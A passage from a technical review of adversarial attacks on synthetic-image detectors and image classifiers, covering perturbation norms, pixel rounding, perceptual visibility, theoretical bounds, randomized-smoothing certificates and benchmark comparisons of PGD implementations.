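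How far an attack can move the detector's score depends on the gradient's L2 norm under an L2 budget, and on the sum of its absolute slopes under an L-infinity budget. If all the slopes are equally large, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 moves the score as far as an L2 budget of 12.2. If only 1% of the image's values affect the score, all with equally large slopes, the same L-infinity budget moves it only as far as an L2 budget of 1.2. Because the conversion between budgets depends on the gradient, nobody can calculate a detector's robust accuracy under l2-PGD from its robust accuracy under an L-infinity attack.

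### An unstated pixel scale

De Rosa and colleagues test their attacks on 224 × 224 crops and report average PSNRs above 36 dB at ε = 8 and above 30 dB at ε = 16. They don't state the pixel scale, even in the revised version of October 2024. Their project page has a GitHub link, and the attack code, if it is there, would show which scale they used. The PSNRs already make some scales much more plausible than others.

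| Possible meaning of ε | PSNR at ε = 8, full budget | PSNR at ε = 16, full budget |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm, 0-to-1 scale | 33.7 dB | 27.7 dB |
| L2 norm after ImageNet rescaling | about 47 dB | about 41 dB |
| L2 norm, 0-to-255 scale | 81.8 dB | 75.8 dB |
| L-infinity norm, 0-to-255 scale | 30.1 dB | 24.0 dB |

De Rosa and colleagues are very unlikely to have measured the L2 norm on the 0-to-255 scale. They also run l2-PGD at strengths up to ε = 64 and remark that image distortion is no longer negligible at high strengths. An L2 norm of 64 on the 0-to-255 scale would change values by 0.16 of a grey level on average, which nobody could see. ImageNet rescaling is harder to exclude because 47 dB is above 36 dB, but "above 36 dB" would be an odd way to describe such a faint change.

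An L2 norm on the 0-to-1 scale fits best, although the reported PSNRs are more than 2 dB higher than a full budget would give. PSNRs of exactly 36 and 30 dB correspond to L2 norms of about 6.1 and 12.3, so the attacks would have left about a quarter of the budget unused. Clipping pixel values at black and white can cause this, and so can taking only a few short steps. Stopping as soon as the label flips is a less likely explanation, because the attack would then tend to stop at a similar distance at both strengths, but these norms differ by a factor of two.

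The averages may also include attacks other than l2-PGD. De Rosa and colleagues use the same symbol ε for all four of their attacks, one of which (DI²-FGSM) takes sign steps on randomly resized and padded copies of the image. Researchers usually give the budget of a sign-step attack as an L-infinity limit, so ε = 8 may refer to different norms within the same experiment. Until someone confirms the scale, it's reasonable to read their l2-PGD budgets as L2 norms on the 0-to-1 scale, but any comparison with other studies should include the caveat that this scale is assumed.

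### Rounding to 8 bits

An attack produces fractional colour values, but PNG and JPEG files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the original image came from such a file, its values start as whole numbers, so rounding removes any change smaller than 0.5 when the attacker saves the result.

Carlini and Farid ran into this problem. Their minimum-norm attack needed an L2 norm of only 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale to get about half of the synthetic images past the detector. That is an RMS change of 0.013 of a grey level, and at most 104 of the 150,528 values can change by half a level or more. Carlini and Farid report that saving the image as a PNG "obliterates the attack", even though PNG compression is lossless. The result still shows that the detector's score is extremely sensitive to its input, but an attacker cannot post such an image online.

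They solved the rounding problem by limiting the change to any value to 1/255 and minimising the number of changed pixels. After each run, the attacker restores the pixels that changed least and leaves them out of all later runs. The resulting image contains only whole grey levels, and the attack survives saving as PNG and even as JPEG. Changing 1% of the pixels made half of the synthetic images pass as real. Even if all three colour values of those pixels change by one level, the L2 norm is only about 0.15. That is roughly eight times the norm of the attack that rounding destroyed, but a tenth of the 1.5 that results from changing every value by one level.

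*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) had already treated rounding as part of the attack. Carlini and Wagner first ignore the restriction to whole levels, then round to the nearest one. If the rounded image is no longer good enough, they try to improve it by changing one pixel value at a time. They count an attack as successful only if it works after this step. They found that rounding rarely made a difference for a one-step sign attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, but they could not ignore it for their own much smaller perturbations.

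The attacker can also do better than rounding to the nearest level. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) describes a search that can round each fractional change either up or down to a whole number. This gives 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ combinations for a 224 × 224 image, so the attacker needs a rule for choosing among them. For instance, a change of 0.3 of a level may be worth rounding up to 1 if the score is very sensitive to that value, while ordinary rounding would round it to 0.

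Rounding matters much less at larger budgets. When typical changes exceed a grey level, the rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 levels, with an RMS of 0.29 levels. Their L2 norm over a 224 × 224 image is about 0.44. The errors are mostly unrelated to the gradient, so they do little to undo the attack at ε = 8, but they can push the final image slightly over the budget. At ε = 3, for example, the norm rises to about 3.03.

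Rounding has the strongest effect on minimum-norm attacks, which stop at the decision boundary. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that rounding can make the attacked classifier correct again, so comparing minimal perturbations may have little practical value. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) avoids this problem by ensuring that the attacked images contain whole grey levels. It then gives their norms on the 0-to-1 scale and states the image size as 3 × 224 × 224.

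### Does the L2 norm measure what people see?

For a given image size, PSNR is only another way of writing the L2 norm, so it adds no independent evidence about visibility. De Rosa and colleagues nevertheless write that PSNRs above 36 and 30 dB "guarantee to avoid visual artifacts". *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, lists PSNR alongside SSIM, which compares luminance, contrast and structure, and LPIPS, which compares the internal responses of a neural network. The survey cautions that such metrics do not always agree with human vision.

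*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people can hardly notice a slight shift or rotation of a picture, although it produces a large distance under the usual norms. If neighbouring values in a 224 × 224 image differ by an RMS of ten grey levels, moving the picture sideways by one pixel produces a change with an L2 norm of about 15, nearly all of an ε = 16 budget. The L2 norm also gives every pixel the same weight, whether it belongs to an eye or to a patch of grass.

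Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured this mismatch in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat at 299 × 299 pixels, and strengthened a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, which they could return to at any time. Of the 68 people recruited, 42 passed the attention checks. For the macaw, the median L2 norm at which they noticed PGD noise was about 1,049 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 4.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. When every value instead moved the same amount towards mid-grey, the median was about 4,402, or 17.3. If the L2 norm measured visibility, the two medians should have been about equal.

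A further test ruled out other pixel norms too. Sen and colleagues changed the red value of 288 pixels in the cat picture by equal amounts. The median participant noticed a change of 62 grey levels when the pixels were scattered at random, but 37 levels were enough when they were around the eyes. A norm that ignores pixel position would give the same threshold in both cases.

The macaw results also help in judging the budgets used against detectors. Participants noticed the PGD noise at an RMS of about 2 grey levels, which corresponds to a PSNR of 42 dB and an L2 norm of about 3.1 in a 224 × 224 image. PSNRs of 36 and 30 dB correspond to RMS values of 4 and 8 levels. By this standard, some viewers would notice the perturbations that De Rosa and colleagues consider free of artefacts. The comparison is rough because it relies on one photograph and on noise computed against an object classifier.

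The results of a more recent experiment are more favourable to the attacker. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds noise to face photographs to stop image generators from imitating the person shown. Volunteers tried to identify the altered photograph in 30 pairs for each budget. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255 on the 0-to-1 scale they did no better than chance, and at 8/255 they were right 60.8% of the time. The RMS changes under these budgets are at most 4 and 8 grey levels, the same as at 36 and 30 dB. The results may differ from the macaw result partly because Sen and colleagues let participants watch the noise appear in a picture they already knew. Someone who sees an image on social media has no original to compare it with.

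The type of noise also affects how visible it is. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test of four attacks on models that process images and text, all with an L-infinity budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Ten participants each saw 40 images and were asked to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two.

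LPIPS predicts what people notice better than the L2 norm does, but not reliably. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw et al., 2020) compared it with people's ability to notice several kinds of attack. LPIPS distances followed human perception more closely than L2 distances did, even when the underlying network was untrained. *SCOOTER* (2025) tested 15 metrics that compare an altered image with its original, using attacks that have no norm limit and may, for example, recolour the image. The best metric's correlation with human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was near zero for three of the attacks.

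Carlini and Farid accept that such norms do not necessarily capture perceptual differences, but argue that a sufficiently small norm still guarantees an imperceptible change. An attack that succeeds within that limit, they say, shows that the detector is fragile, and less restricted attackers would probably do even better. Their argument is convincing for their own one-level changes, which nobody could plausibly see, but it weakens as the budget grows. At ε = 16, visibility depends on the picture and the kind of noise.

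Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, since a classifier that resists them may still fail when someone rotates or recolours the image. They use budgets small enough that the correct label, such as "dog", should stay the same. That criterion sets no useful limit for a synthetic-image detector, because a generated picture remains generated however much noise the attacker adds. The attacker only needs a picture that people still find believable, so some visible grain may be acceptable if the image passes for an old or badly compressed photograph.

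## What theory says about small perturbations

A perturbation with an L2 norm of only 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, like those of Carlini and Farid, can fool a detector because its 150,528 components all push the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same norm barely changes the score because its components mostly cancel out.

### Aligned changes and random noise

Close to an image, where the score is nearly linear, a perturbation of norm ε along the gradient g changes the score by about

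ε‖g‖₂.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove a general version of this estimate, which also covers L-infinity budgets. Random noise of norm ε has a direction unrelated to the gradient. It raises the score as often as it lowers it, and the typical (root-mean-square) change is only

ε‖g‖₂/√d.

For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388. Suppose a detector is exactly linear and a synthetic image scores 1.0, with the decision boundary 0.02 away. The gradient then has norm 1.0/0.02 = 50. Random noise of norm 0.02 typically moves the score by 0.0026. Moving it by 1.0 typically takes noise of norm about 7.8, which is 0.02 per pixel value on the 0-to-1 scale, or 5.1 grey levels. In general, noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value moves a linear score about as far as a perturbation of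 L2 norm σ aligned with the gradient.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the comparison to curved decision boundaries and also considered an attacker who can search only a random subspace of m dimensions. The smallest successful perturbation in that subspace is about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one overall. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the factor is only 10, so a norm of 0.02 becomes 0.2, which is still far too small to see. An attacker therefore needs only a direction with a modest component along the gradient, not the exact gradient.

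The theorem requires the boundary to be nearly flat. For purely random noise (m = 1), a ball touching the boundary from either side must have a radius at least 5d times the distance from the image to the boundary. In the example above, that radius is about 15,000, while the diagonal of the cube of valid images is only 388. When m is 1% of the dimensions, a radius of 10 to 13 is enough. Fawzi and colleagues nevertheless found that their estimates closely matched the behaviour of several deep networks. The support for the factor √d in ordinary image classifiers is therefore more empirical than theoretical.

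Image size also affects vulnerability. If the average change per pixel value stays the same, the L2 budget grows with √d, where d is the number of pixel values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in common networks with random initial weights, the gradient's L2 norm does not shrink as d grows, so the damage also grows with √d. By this estimate, a 224 × 224 image is seven times as vulnerable as a 32 × 32 one. In their experiments, vulnerability still increased with image size after ordinary training and after training on PGD examples, but strong regularisation reduced this effect. The proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations, so it does not directly extend to the vision transformers in CLIP-based detectors.

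### Where the linear picture fails

The estimate ε‖g‖₂ is exact only for infinitesimal changes. At realistic values of ε, the curvature of the score could matter more than its slope, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the slope mattered more in their experiments.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) rules out the strict claim that a network is linear between an image and its adversarial example. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The image and its adversarial example lay in different regions, and the straight line between them crossed more region borders than lines in random directions did. A linear approximation can still be useful if the slope changes little at each border.

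The estimate also fails when rounding reduces the gradient to zero, as in the classifier by Atzmon and colleagues, because it then predicts no vulnerability.

High dimension alone does not make a classifier vulnerable. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), which reviews competing explanations, notes that even linear classifiers do not always have adversarial examples. For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the boundary is the score divided by the gradient norm ‖g‖₂, and this distance is large if the two classes lie far apart in the direction of the gradient. For small perturbations to succeed, the classes must also be close together in a direction that the classifier uses.

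### A prediction for detectors that rely on weak traces

Goodfellow and colleagues compared linear models to "accidental steganography" because a linear model responds to whatever signal best matches its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger. A synthetic-image detector does this by design, because it has to ignore the depicted scene, which accounts for most of the variation between images.

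Suppose a generator adds a trace t to an image that would otherwise pass as a photograph. If a detector correctly classifies both the synthetic image x and the trace-free image x − t, its decision changes somewhere on the line between them. The attacker never needs a perturbation larger than ‖t‖₂, and the distances from the two images to the boundary average at most half of that. A trace of one grey level per value in a 224 × 224 image has a norm of 1.52, so the average distance is at most 0.76.

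This limit applies to every architecture and training method, including adversarial training, if the trace is the only difference the detector can use. Object classifiers have no comparable limit, since turning a picture of a dog into a convincing picture of a cat takes a much larger change. Theory therefore predicts that l2-PGD will defeat trace-based detectors at budgets no larger than the norm of the trace, and that random noise of the same norm will do much less. It also predicts that detectors will become more robust only if they use larger differences between real and synthetic images.

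This is a prediction that only attacks on actual detectors can test. Nobody knows the norm of the traces that current generators leave, and real traces vary with the content of the image.

Some evidence supports the premise that detectors depend on fine detail. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes a test on inpainted images, in which a generator has replaced part of a picture. Restoring the high-frequency statistics of the background reduced the accuracy of four detectors to between 54% and 56%, compared with 61% to 83% after JPEG compression at quality 80. Corvi and colleagues' detector caught only 11% of the restored images, compared with 61% of the compressed ones. But the test did not limit the norm of the change, so it does not show that a small perturbation is enough to fool a detector.

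### A ceiling on AUROC

*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on the similarity between real and synthetic images. It divides a detector into a function φ, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its latent representation), and a decision based on that list. Its theorem uses two quantities.

The first is robustness to noise. A detector is (σ, α)-robust if adding random noise of size σ to φ(x) leaves its decision unchanged with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is averaged over images and noise, separately for real and synthetic images and for each decision.

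The second is the Wasserstein distance W between real and synthetic images. Pairing every real image with a synthetic one gives an average distance between their representations, and W is the smallest average that any pairing can give.

If the noise is Gaussian and the distance is the L2 norm, the theorem states that

AUROC ≤ (ψ − ψ²/2)/(1 − α) + (1 + 2α − 2α²)/(2(1 − α)), with ψ = erf(W/(2√2·σ)),

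where erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The reasoning behind it is that noise makes the representations of real and synthetic images overlap. No detector can separate them where they overlap, and a noise-robust detector makes nearly the same decisions with noise as without. It therefore cannot do much better on clean images than the overlap allows.

With α = 1%, the formula gives these ceilings:

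| Distance W | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.5σ | 0.69 |
| σ | 0.83 |
| 2σ | 0.97 |
| More than about 2.6σ | No limit below 1 |

Only the ratio of W to σ matters. Multiplying every representation by ten would also multiply W by ten, so a value of σ means little without the scale of φ.

The theorem does not show that any particular detector is weak. An accurate detector may not be robust to noise, or W may be large enough to allow both accuracy and robustness. Saberi and colleagues say that finding the exact distance takes a lot of computation, and nobody can calculate it for all photographs and all synthetic images. The theorem is also about random noise, which is much easier to withstand than an attack, so a detector can be highly robust to random noise and still fail under l2-PGD.

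In 2023, Saberi and colleagues trained face-forgery detectors with different amounts of noise in the latent representation. Detectors that could withstand more noise had lower AUROC on clean images. This agrees with the theorem but does not confirm that its ceiling on performance caused the drop, since noisy training can reduce accuracy well below any theoretical limit.

The theorem also implies that the ceiling falls as generators improve and W shrinks. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* reports a decline in accuracy that fits this. The best detector available when each generator came out reached 99.5% on generators from 2022 but only 76% on those from 2026. But detectors would also do worse on generators absent from their training, so the decline cannot be confidently attributed to a smaller W.

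### Upper and lower bounds

For a given detector and image, let r be the L2 norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. If l2-PGD succeeds with a perturbation of norm 0.25, then r is at most 0.25. If it fails at that budget, r may be above or below 0.25, so attacks can only provide upper bounds on r.

The same asymmetry applies to ready-made test sets of attacked images. Eddoubi and colleagues describe their RAID dataset as a "fast and necessary robustness screen". A detector that fails on RAID is not robust, but one that passes may still fail against a stronger attack designed for it.

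A lower bound on r requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every perturbation up to some norm. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that methods for finding r exactly had not scaled to networks with more than about 100,000 activations. An approach that takes less computation is to find a number L such that the score never changes by more than L per unit of L2 distance. With a threshold of 0, r is then at least |f(x)|/L. But multiplying together such limits for each layer makes L enormous. For two standard deep networks, Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, put a closely related limit between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰, and a certificate with an L of that size would guarantee practically nothing.

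### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by replacing the detector with a new one that is easier to analyse. The operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original detector on many noisy copies of the image, and takes the majority decision. Let p be the probability that the original detector gives the majority answer on a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

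R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority decision. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 99% of the time, about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The certificate applies to the smoothed detector. The original may still be vulnerable to much smaller changes.

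The proof considers the worst case. Of all original detectors that give the majority answer with probability p around x, a perturbation δ most affects a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its probability of giving the same answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R.

The two-pixel detector from the earlier example, f = 3a + 4b − 2.4, is linear, so the formula should give its exact distance of 0.2. Noise with σ = 0.2 changes the score by a standard deviation of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. The image scores 1.0, so the detector labels the noisy image synthetic with probability Φ(1), about 84%, which gives R = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. For non-linear detectors, the true distance may be larger than R, but p alone is not enough to guarantee a larger radius, because a linear detector with the same p would fail just beyond R.

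The operator has to estimate p. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the majority class and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence limit for p, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is just under 1.15. Even if all of them agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 at the same σ.

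On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3, with pixel values on the 0-to-1 scale. The larger radius needed more noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. Each certificate took 110 seconds. A radius of 3 is well below the budgets of 8 and 16 in De Rosa and colleagues' attacks, if those budgets are L2 norms on the same scale.

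Later work improved the results by denoising the noisy copies before classifying them. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes adding Gaussian noise, removing it with a pretrained diffusion model, and classifying the result. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) reports that this gave the best certified L2 robustness at the time on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the denoising to each image and reports improvements in both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. The method still takes a lot of computation, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the usual number of noisy copies as tens or hundreds of thousands per image.

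### When rounding invalidates a certificate

The proof behind randomized smoothing assumes exact arithmetic. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier of a single pixel value for which standard smoothing produces a false certificate. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around the value 210/255, but the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is 0.82 away.

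The classifier exploits the way computers round sums. Adding noise to 210/255 often leaves a different pattern in the last digits than adding noise to 0 does. The classifier subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and checks whether the result is unchanged. It can then recognise the original pixel value despite noise that should have hidden it. The same method works on whole images, so a dishonest vendor could obtain false certificates for a known test set.

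To repair the procedure, Voráček and Hein restrict noisy pixel values to whole grey levels and draw them directly from the correct probabilities, computed to high precision, which removes the rounding pattern. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius drops to 0.6, which is valid because it is below 0.82. Because the same noise can be reused for every image, certification of ImageNet-sized images slowed only from 8.65 to 8.67 seconds per image. Certificates for the ordinary networks they tested hardly changed, so the error seems to matter mainly when someone exploits it deliberately.

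### Certificates for synthetic-image detectors

As of October 2026, no L2 certificate appears to have been published for a detector that looks for the traces generators leave unintentionally. The closest result is for watermarks, which a generator's operator adds on purpose. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses smoothing to guarantee that no perturbation within an L2 limit can remove or forge a watermark. Unlike the unintentional traces, a watermark can be designed to be strong enough to survive noise.

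*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* uses "certify" in a different sense. It certifies a picture as authentic if no known generator can reproduce it closely. The researchers attack synthetic images with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, then set the threshold so that at most 1% of these images pass. They acknowledge that a stronger optimiser could exceed the threshold, so the error rate holds only for attacks like those used in the calibration.

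Smoothing may be a poor fit for trace-based detectors because it needs so much noise. Cohen and colleagues used σ between 0.25 and 1, or 64 to 255 grey levels. They argue that larger pictures tolerate more noise because the features that distinguish a dog from a cat are still visible when neighbouring pixels are averaged. However, this averaging removes a generator's high-frequency traces. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) reports that noise with σ = 4, presumably in grey levels, was enough to degrade several CNN-based detectors.

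Training on noisy images should help, but the robustness it can provide is limited. In the most favourable case, the trace is a fixed, exactly known pattern t, and the best possible accuracy on noisy copies is Φ(‖t‖₂/(2σ)). For a trace of one grey level per value and σ = 0.5, that is Φ(1.52), or about 94%. The certified radius is 0.5 × 1.52 = 0.76, half the norm of the trace. Changing σ does not increase this radius, because σ cancels out of the formula. When the trace varies from image to image, the detector has to find it as well as recognise it, and the radius will usually be smaller.

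Removing the noise afterwards cannot restore the lost information. A second theorem by Saberi and colleagues covers images that have gone through noising and then any kind of denoising. They state it for watermarked and unmarked images, but the inequality depends only on the distance between the two groups. For real and synthetic images, the share of synthetic images missed plus the share of real images wrongly flagged is at least

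1 − erf(W/(2√2·σ)),

where W is now the distance between the pixel values themselves. Denoising with a diffusion model could also introduce a new difficulty, since the model fills in fine detail of its own. A photograph that has gone through it may carry the very traces that the detector associates with synthetic images.

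## Steps, step size and restarts on ordinary image classifiers

The strength of l2-PGD depends on the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts from new random points. Researchers have compared these choices mainly on ordinary image classifiers.

### How far the steps must reach

T steps of length α can move an image at most Tα from its starting point. If Tα is smaller than ε, an attack that starts at the original image can't reach the edge of the ball. Suppose an attacker targets a classifier for MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with ε = 2.0, α = 0.1 and 100 steps, on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Tα is then 10, five times ε. Twenty steps in a straight line reach the edge, which leaves 80 for moving along it towards a stronger adversarial example.

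An attack that starts from a random point needs more steps, because such a point lies near the edge of the ball and almost at right angles to the gradient. If the score is linear and clipping plays no role, each step followed by projection changes the angle φ between the perturbation and the best direction to φ′, where

tan φ′ = sin φ / (cos φ + α/ε).

In the MNIST example, α/ε is 0.05, so the first step turns the perturbation by only about 3 degrees. After 20 steps, the perturbation is about 41 degrees from the best direction, and the attack has achieved 76% of the possible change in score. Starting from the unmodified image, 20 steps would have achieved all of it. The random start needs about 50 steps to come within 10 degrees of the best direction, where the attack achieves 98% of the possible change. Tα ≥ ε is therefore a minimum requirement, and a random start needs Tα to be well above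 ε.

Longer steps turn the perturbation faster. With α = 2ε, two steps are enough to come within 10 degrees. But longer steps also overshoot more, so a step size that works well early in the search may be too large at the end.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to start with long steps and shorten them when progress stalls. The user chooses only the number of iterations. The step size η starts at 2ε, the diameter of the ball. Under L2, each iteration computes

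zₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · g/‖g‖₂)

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)),

where g is the gradient of the attacker's objective and P the projection onto the allowed set. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second adds momentum by combining 75% of that step with 25% of the previous move, which steadies the search while the steps are long.

At certain checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve η. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Either of two conditions triggers a halving:

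- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the objective. At the first checkpoint, this means 16 or fewer of 22.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best value has not improved since then.

Each time the step size is halved, the search resumes from the best point found so far. In 100 iterations, the step size can fall from 2ε to ε/64. With the MNIST budget of ε = 2.0, it would fall from 4.0 to about 0.03, compared with a fixed step of 0.1.

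### Comparison with fixed steps

For L-infinity attacks, Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on the 43 networks they used to compare losses. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the logit difference. Its average gain over the single best fixed setting was modest, at 0.84 percentage points with cross-entropy and 0.96 with the logit difference.

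Results on individual networks can differ greatly from the average. With the difference-of-logits ratio as the loss, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang kept 54.8% accuracy against PGD with a step of ε/10, but only 35.2% with a step of 2ε. Auto-PGD was slightly less effective than PGD with the 2ε step. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the gradient, so that very long steps work as a kind of informed random search.

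Their L2 results are much more uniform. They cover only six networks, five for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5 and one for ImageNet at ε = 3, both on the 0-to-1 scale. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy varied across the fixed-step versions and Auto-PGD by at most 0.21 points on any CIFAR-10 network and by 0.4 points on the ImageNet one. A step of 2ε, often a poor choice under L-infinity, was the best fixed setting on three of the five CIFAR-10 networks. Changing the loss in Auto-PGD changed robust accuracy by 0.35 to 0.8 points.

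A likely reason is that all six networks had been trained to resist L2 attacks, which tends to make the score smoother within the ball. If the score is almost linear there, any reasonable step size leads to nearly the same point. These results therefore don't show that step size is unimportant on undefended networks.

Targeting nine wrong classes in turn mattered more, lowering robust accuracy on the six networks by another 0.4 to 2.6 points. An attacker can't do this against a two-class detector.

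### AutoAttack and published robustness

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using the targeted loss with nine wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

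Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks with deterministic outputs. It produced lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. In the exception, the original evaluation came out 0.03 points lower, using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Those restarts total 36,000 steps per image, while AutoAttack uses 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 queries.

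The L2 claims held up better. In 2020, the five CIFAR-10 networks had between 88.0% and 91.1% accuracy on clean images and between 66.1% and 72.9% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.5. The original papers had overstated accuracy under attack by 0.1 to 3.9 points. The ImageNet network had 55.3% accuracy on clean images and 28.3% under attack at ε = 3, compared with a reported 35.1%. On all six networks, the targeted version of Auto-PGD alone gave the same result as AutoAttack's four attacks together.

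### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. The implementations came from six software libraries and the attack inventors' own code. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 gradient steps.

They score each attack over a whole range of budgets. For every image, they take the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks found, and treat its norm d* as the best known distance. The range ends at ε₀, the budget at which these best perturbations fool the network on every image. The score compares the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy with the area under the best known curve. Because that area equals an average distance, the definition amounts to

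score = Σ(ε₀ − min(d, ε₀)) / Σ(ε₀ − d*),

where d is the distance the attack found and the sums run over the images that the network originally classified correctly. An attack that always matches the best known distance scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

An attack can score high even if it needs considerably larger perturbations than another attack. Suppose it needs a norm of 0.3 to flip an image that another attack flips with 0.2. When ε₀ is 0.6, that image contributes 0.3 out of a possible 0.4, or 75%. If one very robust image raises ε₀ to 2.0, the same image's contribution becomes 1.7 out of 1.8, or 94%.

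Attacks with a fixed budget, such as l2-PGD, have to run several times to find the smallest successful ε. Cinà and colleagues gave them ten runs, starting at ε = 1 under L2, so each run had about 100 steps. Auto-PGD and DDN, the minimum-norm attack by Rony and colleagues, still tied for first under L2 on CIFAR-10, with an average of 92.9%. On ImageNet, DDN came first and the targeted version of Auto-PGD came second, with 98.1%. No attack that ranked first under any norm used a fixed step size, and nearly all the top attacks normalised the gradient or did something similar.

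The results for plain PGD depended heavily on the library. The table gives L2 scores for two of the CIFAR-10 networks. BIM here is an L2 version of the iterative attack by Kurakin and colleagues.

| Attack | Library | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | Foolbox | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Auto-PGD | Original code | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| BIM | Foolbox | 97.4% | 95.3% |
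| PGD | ART | 96.1% | 93.3% |
| PGD | Torchattacks | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| PGD | Foolbox | 93.6% | 86.4% |
| PGD | AdvLib | 78.5% | 29.4% |
| One-step gradient attack | Foolbox | 45.5% | 35.9% |
| BIM | ART | 34.2% | 23.8% |

AdvLib's PGD eventually fooled the adversarially trained network on every image, but it used much larger perturbations than necessary and scored lower than a one-step attack. AdvLib's Auto-PGD performed well, scoring 95.7% on the same network. The quality of one attack in a library is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the others.

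Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise the same experiments and warn that robustness certificates based on weak attacks may be invalid. Their main example is Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10, which scored 90.9% in a good implementation and 26% in ART. They do not name the norm, but the 2024 results show that this was an L1 attack, which limits the sum of absolute changes. By default, ART started the attack from five random points instead of one, and used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. The gap was smaller under L2, where the ART version averaged 71.5% over the five CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 92.9% for the original.

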